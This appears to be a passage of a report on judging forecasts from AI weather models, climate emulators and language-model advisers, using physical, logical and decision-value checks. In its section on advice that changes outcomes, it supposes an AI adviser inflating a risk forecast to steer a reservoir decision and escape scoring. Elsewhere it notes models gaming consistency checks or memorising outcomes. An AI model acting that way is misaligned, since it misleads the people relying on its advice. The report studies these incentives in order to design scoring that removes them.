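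| Model | Average temperature error, days 6–10 (°C) | Error in the average change of the Arctic winds, days 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 1.76 | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 2.17 | 0.09 |
| GraphCast | 2.29 | 0.17 |

The last column gives errors in standard deviations of an index of the wind pattern. FengWu had the smallest ordinary errors at every lead time, but by day ten it was the worst of the three at reproducing how the Arctic winds respond. An evaluator who looked only at ordinary errors would have picked the wrong model for studying this process.

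The 672 combinations all come from the same 772 dates and overlap heavily, so they are far from independent tests. Some also depend on conditions up to 30 days earlier, which the models did not receive, so a model could fail those tests even if it had learned the physics correctly.

### Climate emulators

Physical checks matter most for climate emulators, because their projections can't be checked for decades and small errors have more time to build up. One remedy for this buildup is to correct a model's output as it runs. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports that restoring hydrostatic balance and limiting extreme values keeps AI weather models stable for several simulated years without retraining. But a stable model can still respond wrongly to a warmer ocean or more carbon dioxide.

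In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) tested eight emulators from an international comparison project. Developers trained the emulators on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The emulators simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, and the last ten years were the test period. Their inputs included observed sea temperatures and sea ice, but not carbon dioxide.

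According to ERA5, land warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014. Most physics-based simulations showed 0.63 to 1.06°C of warming. The machine-learned emulators ranged from a cooling of 0.28°C to a warming of 1.18°C, although the trend was in their training data. Learning to predict the next few hours or days evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic trend over decades.

Even the emulators that matched the record didn't always do so for the right reasons. Most of them correctly showed the lower stratosphere, the layer above the weather, cooling. Changes in carbon dioxide and ozone caused that cooling, but neither was an input to the emulators. Sea temperatures rose over the same period, so the emulators could have learned to predict the cooling from the warmer sea instead.

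Another emulator, cBottle-1-3, reproduced the regular reversal of winds high above the equator, but only during its training period. Its land temperatures followed ERA5 until 2014 and then fell back toward their long-term average. Both results suggest that it had partly memorized the record, much as a language model can memorize the answers to a hindcast.

ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that takes carbon dioxide as an input, reproduced the warming over land well. To isolate the effect of carbon dioxide, Baxter and colleagues ran it 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with carbon dioxide held constant. Both sets of runs used observed sea temperatures. With constant carbon dioxide, the land no longer warmed. In physics-based models, by contrast, land warms mostly because the sea does. Holding carbon dioxide and other outside influences at preindustrial levels reduced land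 warming in these models only from 0.90 to 0.60°C.

A simplified example shows why this matters for projections. Suppose that over the training period the sea warmed by 0.4°C, carbon dioxide rose by 60 parts per million and the land warmed by 1°C. In one emulator, warming on land depends only on the sea's temperature, and in another it depends only on carbon dioxide. Both fit the record perfectly, so any score based on the training period would be the same for both. If carbon dioxide then stays level while the sea warms by another 0.2°C, the first predicts 0.5°C of further warming on land and the second predicts none.

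Physics-based models are an imperfect standard for such tests. They overestimate the warming high above the tropics by almost a factor of two, while ACE2-ERA5 and one version of NeuralGCM come closer to the observed warming. But ACE2-ERA5 showed almost no warming there when carbon dioxide was held constant, so it came closer to the observations through a mechanism that physics-based models don't support. NeuralGCM's warming over land was the most consistent with physics-based models, perhaps because it solves physical equations for large-scale airflow.

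If the water authority's adviser relies on an emulator for rainfall in the 2030s, the authority could ask for runs that change sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately. If the emulator's response contradicts well-established physics, the authority would have good reason to reject the projection now. If the emulator and the physics-based models disagree where the physics is uncertain, past observations may not show which is right, and the authority would do better to plan for both projections.

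## Logical checks on language-model forecasts

Suppose the water authority's adviser gives a 30% chance that the reservoir will run low within ten years. In a separate session, the authority asks how likely the reservoir is to stay above its intake pipes for the whole decade, and the adviser answers 85%. The second answer implies a 15% chance of running low, so the authority can tell without waiting ten years that at least one answer is wrong. The gap matters because 30% is above the authority's 20% threshold for building and 15% is below it.

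Probability theory constrains a set of forecasts somewhat as physics constrains a weather map, but far more loosely. Conservation laws tie a weather forecast to the current state of the atmosphere, while probability theory only links forecasts to one another. It allows any probability from 0 to 100% for a single event, as long as the probabilities that the event will and won't happen add up to 100%, so 30% and 70% are as acceptable as 1% and 99%.

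### The rules and the size of a violation

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models against ten rules of this kind. The table shows five of them. D means that a severe drought occurs within ten years, and L means that the reservoir runs low in that time.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(L) + P(not L) = 1 | 30% for L, 85% for not L |
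| Consequence | If X implies Y, P(X) ≤ P(Y) | 25% for running low within five years, 20% within ten |
| Conjunction | P(D) + P(L) − 1 ≤ P(D and L) ≤ the smaller of P(D) and P(L) | 20% for D, 30% for L, 25% for both |
| Conditional probability | P(D) × P(L given D) = P(D and L) | 20% for D, 70% for L given D, 20% for both (should be 14%) |
| Expected evidence | P(L) = P(L given D) P(D) + P(L given not D) P(not D) | 20% for D, 70% for L with a drought, 20% without one, 40% overall (should be 30%) |

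The other five cover rewordings of a question, events joined by "or", and longer combinations.

A language model's answers can vary by a point or two from run to run, so it helps to measure how large a violation is. Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who replaces the forecasts with new ones and earns the resulting improvement in the log score. The violation is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee, whatever happens. If the forecasts are f for an event and g for its opposite, that profit is

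V = −2 ln[√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)].

For forecasts of 0.5 that an event happens and 0.6 that it doesn't, the square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.010. The trader earns this amount by changing the forecasts to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first change and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second.

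Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01. For the same discrepancy, V is larger when a probability is near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their V is 0.057. A second measure, which they call frequentist, compares the discrepancy with the random variation expected if the forecaster had estimated each probability from 400 simulated futures.

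### Does consistency predict accuracy?

These checks don't require known outcomes, so evaluators can use them on forecasts of future events and avoid the leakage problem that Zhang and Stadie studied. But the checks can substitute for measures of accuracy only if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate.

Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Some models counted as two forecasters, one with an instruction to reason first and one without. The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all of which settled between May and August 2024. The table shows how closely each forecaster's average violation V correlated with its Brier score.

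| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues highlight correlations above 0.9, but only one of the 40 (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures) is that high, at 0.92, so luck probably contributed. The sample was also small, with at most 14 forecasters left after they excluded those with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Even if those 14 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.97 for the conditional check and from 0.10 to 0.86 for negation on the same questions.

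Excluding very weak models was meant to be cautious, since they would probably have been both inconsistent and inaccurate, which would have strengthened the correlation. But the results therefore cover only forecasters known to beat a coin flip, and an evaluator of ten-year forecasts usually can't know in advance whether a forecaster does.

More capable models may simply do better at everything. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined checks correlated with the Brier scores only slightly more strongly when measured with V (0.62 and 0.49), but clearly more strongly with the frequentist measure (0.85 and 0.66).

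Some checks may be more informative partly because they are harder to pass with vague answers. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and expected evidence. It fails the conditional check, with a V of 0.069, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails had the highest correlations between V and the Brier score.

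### Repairing the answers

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be less accurate, making them consistent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked the model a logically related question, then replaced the original answer with the one the imaginary trader would choose. They ran up to four rounds of this on the news questions. The table gives the average V and the Brier score after four rounds.

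| | Original | Repaired for negation | Repaired for rewording | Repaired for expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Conditional probability | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Repairing negation nearly eliminated violations of that check but doubled violations of the conditional check, and the forecasts became less accurate. Brier scores were slightly better after the other two repairs, perhaps because those repairs effectively average several answers. Paleka and colleagues concluded that repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or results on checks they hadn't targeted.

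### The questions due by 2028

Paleka and colleagues also published 900 questions that settle by 2028 and 3,000 checks built from them. One question is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it failed 49% of the negation checks, 66% of the conditional checks and 7% of the consequence checks.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used the same set to test a model they had trained on outcomes. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and rewarded it for accurate and well-calibrated answers to about 52,000 questions generated from news. They didn't train it to be consistent.

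| Check | V before training | V after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Conditional probability | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Consistency improved on nine of the ten checks but got 46% worse on negation. Overall, it improved by 15%, or by 4% on the frequentist measure. (The paper's main text gives 44% and 19%, which don't match its detailed results.) Learning to forecast seems to make a model somewhat more consistent, while the repairs suggest that forcing a model to be consistent helps its accuracy much less. Both findings come from a single small model.

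When the 2028 questions resolve, researchers will be able to check whether consistency on three-year questions predicted accuracy for the models that answered in 2024 and 2025. A model that answers today has a much easier task, because it is forecasting about one year ahead instead of three.

### Results from 2026 models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. In separate sessions, they asked for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of one, two or three ranges, such as "the lowest or the highest".

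Instead of checking one rule at a time, they calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against all 14 answers together:

ℓ = max over b of [min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the amount bet on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j and 0 otherwise. ℓ is also the smallest δ for which some coherent set of probabilities lies within δ of every answer. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one answer must differ from the true probability by at least ℓ. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 on an event and its opposite, ℓ is 0.05, so at least one of them is off by five percentage points or more.

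The average ℓ ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, which is better evidence than the earlier 0.92 because it comes from a single overall measure rather than the best of many. But it covers only one narrow kind of question, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would make their answers both accurate and coherent.

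With the same 100 cases, coherence distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier score distinguished only 32. Coherence would have a great advantage over the Brier score where few outcomes are known, if it were still linked to accuracy there.

The way Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions also affected coherence. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included a news headline about the company, and even when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Some irrelevant remarks raised ℓ about tenfold. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once reduced ℓ almost to zero, so coherent forecasts in a single answer don't show that the same model would be consistent across separate conversations. Evaluators should ask related questions separately, as different users would.

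Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average ℓ was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 respectively, over three times the next-day figure but with no clear trend as the horizon lengthened. The prompt for these questions was longer and more complicated, which may account for the increase.

### Testing how a forecast changes

An adviser that updates its forecast of one event every year provides another kind of check. Let pₜ be the forecast at time t. If the adviser could expect the next forecast to be higher, it should raise the current one now, so a coherent forecaster's expected next forecast equals the current one. It follows that

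E(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = pₜ(1 − pₜ) − E[pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)].

The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected reduction in uncertainty, where uncertainty is measured by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The equality also holds for the totals over many revisions, and the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin based a test on it.

Suppose an adviser first forecasts 30% for each of many reservoirs, and after several years half of the forecasts are at 10% and half at 50%. Uncertainty starts at 0.21 and ends at an average of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, so it falls by 0.04 whatever the forecasts were in between.

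| Route from 30% | Total movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to 10% or 50% | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| In four steps of five points | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| To 5% or 55%, then back to 10% or 50% | 0.065 | 0.04 |

The second adviser reacts too slowly, so anyone who sees the first step can predict the next. The third overreacts and has to reverse. You can't detect either fault from a single reservoir, because real news sometimes points the same way several times in a row or cancels out.

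*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends the idea to forecasts that give a full distribution. It uses a probability integral transform (PIT) histogram with the later forecast in place of the observation. Over many cases, values drawn from the later forecasts should fall equally often in each range to which the earlier forecasts gave equal probability.

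A good forecaster can fail a check for predictable drift if the evaluator drops questions once they settle. Suppose a reservoir has a 3.5% chance of running low each year. The chance that it runs low within ten years is 30%, and after one uneventful year, the chance for the remaining nine is 27%. Forecasts on questions that are still open therefore drift down predictably. The rare jumps to 100%, when the reservoir does run low, balance this drift, but only if the evaluator keeps the settled questions in the sample.

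The other is noise in the answers. If each stated probability has an independent random error with variance v, the errors add 2v to the measured movement at each revision but, on average, add nothing to the reduction in uncertainty. With typical errors of five percentage points, they add 0.04 to the movement over eight revisions, as much as the genuine movement in the example.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this noise when they studied five leading models. The models chose batches of simulated experiments in chemistry and biology, saw the results and chose again. A second language model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option being the best. All five overreacted to new data, especially to the first batch.

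*Martingale Score* (2025) had reported the opposite on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, where models tended to entrench their initial view as they reasoned. Noise can't explain that entrenchment, because noise makes forecasters appear to overreact. The two results more likely differ because those models were mostly thinking further about a question, while Akke and colleagues kept giving theirs new measurements. An adviser could have both faults, so evaluators should test how it revises its forecasts under the conditions in which people will use it.

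### Jumpy weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long worried about jumpiness, where successive forecasts for the same day switch back and forth. For example, Monday's forecast for Saturday might be wet, Tuesday's dry and Wednesday's wet again. One measure of jumpiness, the flip-flop index, adds up the changes that move the forecast further from the final value. If successive forecasts for Saturday's temperature are 17, 19, 18 and 20°C and the final value is 20°C, only the step from 19 to 18 counts, so the index is 1°C.

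Göcke and colleagues used this index to compare Germany's machine-learned AICON with the physics-based ICON in April 2026. AICON was significantly steadier for wind, humidity, pressure and rain at all lead times, but it wasn't consistently more accurate. Over the year to February 2026, it was more accurate than ICON for most surface variables in the first few days but less accurate for surface pressure after about day two. AICON's forecasts also contain less fine detail, which may partly explain why they change less.

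Research on the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre and the UK's Met Office supports the same conclusion. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), that research found only a weak correlation between jumpiness and error. Its jumpiness index divides the difference between successive forecasts by their spread, so it can be calculated without observations.

Jumpiness indices measure how much a forecast moved, while the test by Augenblick and Rabin also compares that movement with how much the forecast should have moved. A forecast should usually move somewhat, since one that stays steady may be ignoring new evidence, such as a satellite image. Users may still prefer steady forecasts, but steadiness doesn't show that a forecast is accurate.

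### Coherent but wrong

Forecasts can pass every logical check and still be inaccurate. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which states that nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against a set of forecasts if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. That distribution doesn't have to resemble the world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are still perfectly coherent.

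An adviser's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate. Suppose a reservoir's true chance of running low is 3.5% a year, or 30% over ten years, but the adviser calculates every answer from a model in which the yearly chance is 1%. It gives 9.6% for running low within ten years, 90.4% for not running low in that time and 4.9% for running low within five years, and its conditional forecasts fit these exactly. A rival gives ten-year forecasts of 32% for running low and 72% for not running low, which add up to 104%. The first adviser is more coherent, but its expected Brier score on whether the reservoir runs low within ten years is 0.042 worse than the best possible, compared with 0.0004 for the rival.

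Tests of revisions don't expose the first adviser's error quickly either, because its forecasts fall slightly after each uneventful year, as its model implies they should. Across 100 independent reservoirs, its forecasts imply that about one a year will run low, but the true average is 3.5, so evidence against it accumulates only as reservoirs run low.

A failed check is much more conclusive than a pass. If an adviser's answers imply 30% in one wording and 15% in another, the authority knows that at least one of them is 7.5 points or more from the truth, and it can reject the adviser if its decision needs more precision than that. A pass gives the authority little reason to prefer 9.6% to 30%, and even less if the developer trained the system on the checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. When they repaired GPT-4o-mini's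 answers to satisfy the negation check, its forecasts were no better.

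## Judging advice by the decisions it supports

A forecast can be accurate without being useful. To judge advice by the decisions it supports, an evaluator has to compare what the water authority would spend with the advice and without it. This comparison is hard when the decision changes the outcome.

### Turning advice into claims

"Dangerous winds are possible on the coast this weekend" is too vague to score, and so is "you should seriously consider a second reservoir." An evaluator could turn the two into these claims:

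| | Weather warning | AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Wind gust | Low water level |
| Place | Harbor wind gauge | Main reservoir |
| Period | Saturday and Sunday | 2027 to 2036 |
| Threshold | At least 50 knots | Below the intake pipes |
| Probability | 40% | 30% or 5%, depending on the action |
| Action it depends on | None | 30% if the authority doesn't build, 5% if it does |

The wind forecast needs no condition, because closing the harbor doesn't calm the wind.

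Under the original wording, if a gust reaches 45 knots at the harbor and 60 knots a few kilometers inland, a supporter can call the warning a success while a critic calls it a false alarm. "Possible" is also vague. If the winds arrive, the warning's Brier score is 0.90 if "possible" meant 5% and 0.16 if it meant 60%. The adviser should therefore confirm the written claims before anyone knows the outcome.

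An official definition only partly solves the problem, because the public may not share it. The US weather agency NOAA counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado comes at a different place or time than forecast, or if nobody can confirm one. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) describes an earlier survey of 804 US residents, who defined false alarms in many other ways. Some judged by whether their own property had been at risk, and others thought the term meant a siren going off by accident.

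### When a forecast is worth acting on

Suppose a user can pay C to avoid a loss L. Acting costs C whatever happens, and not acting costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C/L.

If a second reservoir costs $200 million and a shortage would cost $1 billion, C/L is 0.2, which is the authority's 20% threshold for building.

This cost–loss model assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If building only lowers the chance of a shortage from p₀ to p₁, the authority should build when p₀ − p₁ is greater than C/L. Forecasts of 30% and 5% justify building, but 30% and 15% don't. The authority therefore needs to know the chance of a shortage both if it builds and if it does nothing.

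Relative economic value measures how much a user saves by following a forecast:

V = (E of climatology − E of the forecast) / (E of climatology − E of perfect foresight).

Here E is the average expense per case. As JWGFVR explains, this is a skill score for expense. Someone who knows only the event's long-run frequency s must either always protect or never protect, so climatology costs the smaller of C and sL. Perfect foresight costs sC. A forecast with a hits, b false alarms and c misses in n cases costs

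E = [(a + b)C + cL] / n.

Finley's tornado forecasts, with 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses, would have helped some users and harmed others. Suppose two users would each lose $1,000 in every tornado they hadn't protected against.

| Total expense over 2,803 forecasts | Protection costs $20 | Protection costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Never protecting | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Following Finley | $25,000 | $73,000 |
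| Perfect foresight | $1,020 | $25,500 |
| Relative economic value | +0.52 | −0.86 |

The user with cheap protection saves about half their expense. The other user pays for 72 false alarms at $500 each and would do better to ignore Finley. His forecasts have value only for users with a C/L between 0.9% and 28%, the frequencies of tornadoes after he forecast none and after he forecast one. The value is greatest when C/L equals the overall tornado frequency of 1.8%, where it equals his Peirce skill score.

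### Equal Brier scores, unequal value

A probability forecast lets each user choose their own threshold for acting, instead of the single threshold built into a yes-or-no forecast. But even probability forecasts with the same Brier score can differ in value. Suppose a fifth of all reservoirs run low. Adviser A gives half of the reservoirs a 10% chance of running low and the other half 30%. Adviser B gives four fifths of them a 15% chance and the remaining fifth 40%. Both advisers are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.15.

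| User's C/L | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 0 | 0.08 |

A user with a C/L of 35% would never act on A's forecasts, and a user with a C/L of 12% would always act on B's, so neither learns anything useful.

The Brier score doesn't show these differences because it averages over users. Suppose L is 1 and the forecast is p. If the event happens, every user with a C/L above p did not protect and loses 1 − C/L more than with perfect foresight. If it doesn't happen, every user with a C/L below p protected unnecessarily and wasted C/L. When users' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average excess expense is (1 − p)²/2 if the event happens and p²/2 if it doesn't, which is half the Brier score in both cases. Real users' ratios are rarely spread so evenly, and the water authority has only one ratio.

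Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, measured how much value probabilities can add. They turned Aardvark Weather, a machine-learned model that makes a single forecast directly from raw observations, into an ensemble of 49 members. They tested both versions on 2018 data, using events such as temperatures in the hottest 10% for a location.

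The ensemble's average and the single forecast had equal errors when predicting temperature at weather stations one day ahead. But the ensemble's highest relative economic value was about 0.7, compared with 0.47 for the single forecast. For unusual heat, the ensemble had value for users with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) between 1% and 71%, and the single forecast only for those between 6% and 56%. At about 30 Pacific stations, the ensemble's average was less accurate than the single forecast two to four days ahead, but the ensemble was still more valuable.

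Part of this advantage arises because the test treated the single forecast as a probability of either 0 or 100%. A weather service could use the model's past errors to turn its output into more moderate probabilities, which would probably narrow the gap. Probabilities also can't create value when a model has little information. For strong winds at stations, neither version had any value from day seven onward.

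Some published values are optimistic because the evaluator picks the best threshold after seeing the outcomes. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which tests six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, tries each available probability threshold and reports the highest value for each C/L. To get that value, a user would have to know the best threshold in advance, and with few settled cases, which threshold comes out best may depend largely on chance.

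It is especially hard to provide useful forecasts to users who have very cheap protection against very large losses. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that AI models struggled to provide value for rain and wind when C/L was below 1%. One general obstacle is that the share of a 50-member ensemble predicting an event can't represent a probability between 0 and 2%.

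### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond next time. If that costs R, acting costs C + (1 − p)R on average, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + R) / (L + R).

If C is 20% of L and R is 10% of L, the threshold rises from 20% to 27%. A missed event can also damage trust, which would lower the threshold again.

Researchers disagree about how large R is. Roughly three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2016, Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the false alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they reported taking protective action. People who *thought* false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, the study relied on people's own reports, and false alarm ratios were high almost everywhere surveyed, averaging nearly 90%,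 so it couldn't show much about the effect of a low ratio.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter looked at casualties instead. They compared areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004 and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm ratio raised expected tornado deaths by 12% to 29%. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

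Two sources describe the results of a University of Washington experiment differently. PreventionWeb calls it the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, while Lim and colleagues cite it for the finding that lowering the false alarm ratio didn't significantly affect compliance. Both could be right if only a large change in the ratio matters. In the experiment, people were also more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

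That result fits the argument in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* that people stop responding mostly when they see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Giving AI advice as probabilities would be reasonable for the same reason. A manager who is told there is a 30% chance of a shortage has less reason to dismiss the adviser after one wet decade than a manager who is told there will be a shortage.

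### When the advice changes the outcome

In June 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, ordered people to leave coastal properties because forecasters expected powerful waves. Damage was limited, and some people called the warning an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) point out in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that sound precautions can look like overreaction when damage is avoided or the hazard is milder than forecast.

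Separating the claims helps evaluators tell these apart. The forecast of large waves was right, since one buoy recorded a wave of about 10 meters. The harm to people depended on whether they left, but the flooding did not, so evaluators can also fairly score any forecast of flooding.

Warnings can change that harm a great deal. In a doctoral thesis, Jiang estimated that introducing emergency phone alerts in the United States in 2012 reduced storm deaths by 4.3 per event day. Jiang attributed a sudden change in deaths at that time to the alerts, so anything else that changed then could bias the estimate. If the estimate is right, a forecast that correctly predicted deaths without alerts would look far too high once people had received them.

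This problem mostly doesn't arise with weather forecasts, because the atmosphere doesn't react to them. An evaluator can therefore calculate what every user would have paid under either choice, as in the Finley example. The evaluator can't do this for the reservoir, because building it changes the chance of a shortage.

Suppose 100 water authorities have one reservoir each, and an adviser correctly tells them that each reservoir has a 30% chance of running low unless its authority builds another. They all build one, which cuts the chance to 5%, so about five of the original reservoirs will run low. If an evaluator scores the 30% forecasts against those outcomes, the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.11. A rival who had wrongly forecast a 5% chance without building would get a better score, 0.0475, because the authorities acted on the correct forecast and lowered the risk.

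### Conditional forecasts and the option nobody tried

The natural remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each option and score only the forecast for the option chosen. This requires only a clear record of the forecasts and the decision. But if the authority builds, the 30% forecast for not building stays unchecked.

Comparing authorities that built with others that didn't may not fill this gap, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose half of all reservoirs have a 40% chance of running low and half have a 4% chance, and building cuts either chance by three quarters. If only the authorities at high risk build, 10% of their reservoirs will run low, compared with 4% of the others, so building would appear to cause shortages.

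Neighboring places can also be a poor comparison because warnings spread. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* tracked 580,000 phones during the 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile, and found that many people also left areas that had received no warning. Comparing warned and unwarned areas would understate the effect of the alerts.

Scoring only the chosen option also gives the adviser a reason to steer the decision. Suppose the adviser believes that the chance of a shortage is 10% without a new reservoir and 5% with one. The authority shouldn't build, because it would spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. If the adviser honestly forecasts 10%, its expected Brier score is 0.09. If it instead claims 40% without a new reservoir, the authority builds, and nobody can ever check the 40%. The adviser is then scored only on its 5% forecast, which has a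 better expected score of 0.0475.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar problem in a market that pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert believes solar's chance is only one third and agrees with the forecast for wind. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

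This can happen even if the AI system doesn't intend it. If developers train the system on the scores of decisions it influenced, training will favor whatever improves those scores.

### Choosing at random, occasionally

Chen, Kash and colleagues show how to remove the incentive. The decision maker gives every option some chance of selection, then divides the score by that chance. If option a has probability πₐ and the forecast for it has an ordinary score sₐ, the expected total is

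Σ πₐ × (E[sₐ] / πₐ) = Σ E[sₐ].

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same total score as if the decision maker had tried every option. This is a decision scoring rule, and the division by πₐ is inverse-probability weighting. Chen, Kash and colleagues compare it to grading by a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if any of them might be graded and those less likely to be graded carry more weight.

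Suppose the authority follows the advice 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. The honest adviser now expects a total of 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375. The adviser who falsely claims 40% expects 0.18 + 0.0475 = 0.2275, which is worse. Every option in such a market must have a nonzero chance of being chosen, because if the decision maker never tries an option, two experts who disagree only about that option have no reason to give different answers.

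Randomizing also lets evaluators learn how the rejected option would have turned out, because chance decides which cases receive it. But the results are noisy, because with a 5% share, only about 50 of 1,000 decisions test the rejected option, and each is weighted by 20. A Brier score of 0.81 on one of those decisions becomes 16.2, or 81 if the share is 1%. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), an earlier paper by the same group, proves that the most a decision maker might have to pay experts grows without limit as the chance of trying an option approaches zero.

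The decision maker must also be willing to carry out the worse option sometimes. The 2011 paper describes a manager who uses forecasts to decide which of two software developers to hire, and notes that no manager would credibly promise to hire the slower one occasionally. The method suits frequent, low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as how to word a reminder to save water. It doesn't suit a one-off decision such as whether to build a reservoir, and it would be unethical to withhold evacuation orders at random from towns in the path of a fire.

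Randomizing only close calls would cost less. If building would prevent the whole loss, not building costs the authority $20 million on average when the forecast is 22% and $400 million when it is 60%. But evaluators would learn only about close calls, and an adviser could avoid the test by giving more extreme forecasts.

### Asking only for a recommendation

Decision makers who can't randomize could ask for a recommendation and reward the adviser according to the result, much as a company might give a consultant shares. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that this can give a single expert an incentive to recommend the best option. It requires a measurable result, such as the authority's total costs, and the authority still wouldn't learn how good the alternative was. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes a proof that, when reports drive the decision, only the expected benefit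 of the recommended option can be elicited truthfully.

An adviser may also have a stake in the decision. If the supplier of the AI adviser also builds reservoirs, for example, it profits if the decision is to build one. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules that compensate such experts for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests. The decision maker has to know how large those interests are. Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision can't affect the outcome being forecast, so the method suits forecasts of rainfall better than forecasts of shortages, which a new reservoir could prevent.

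### When people react to the forecast itself

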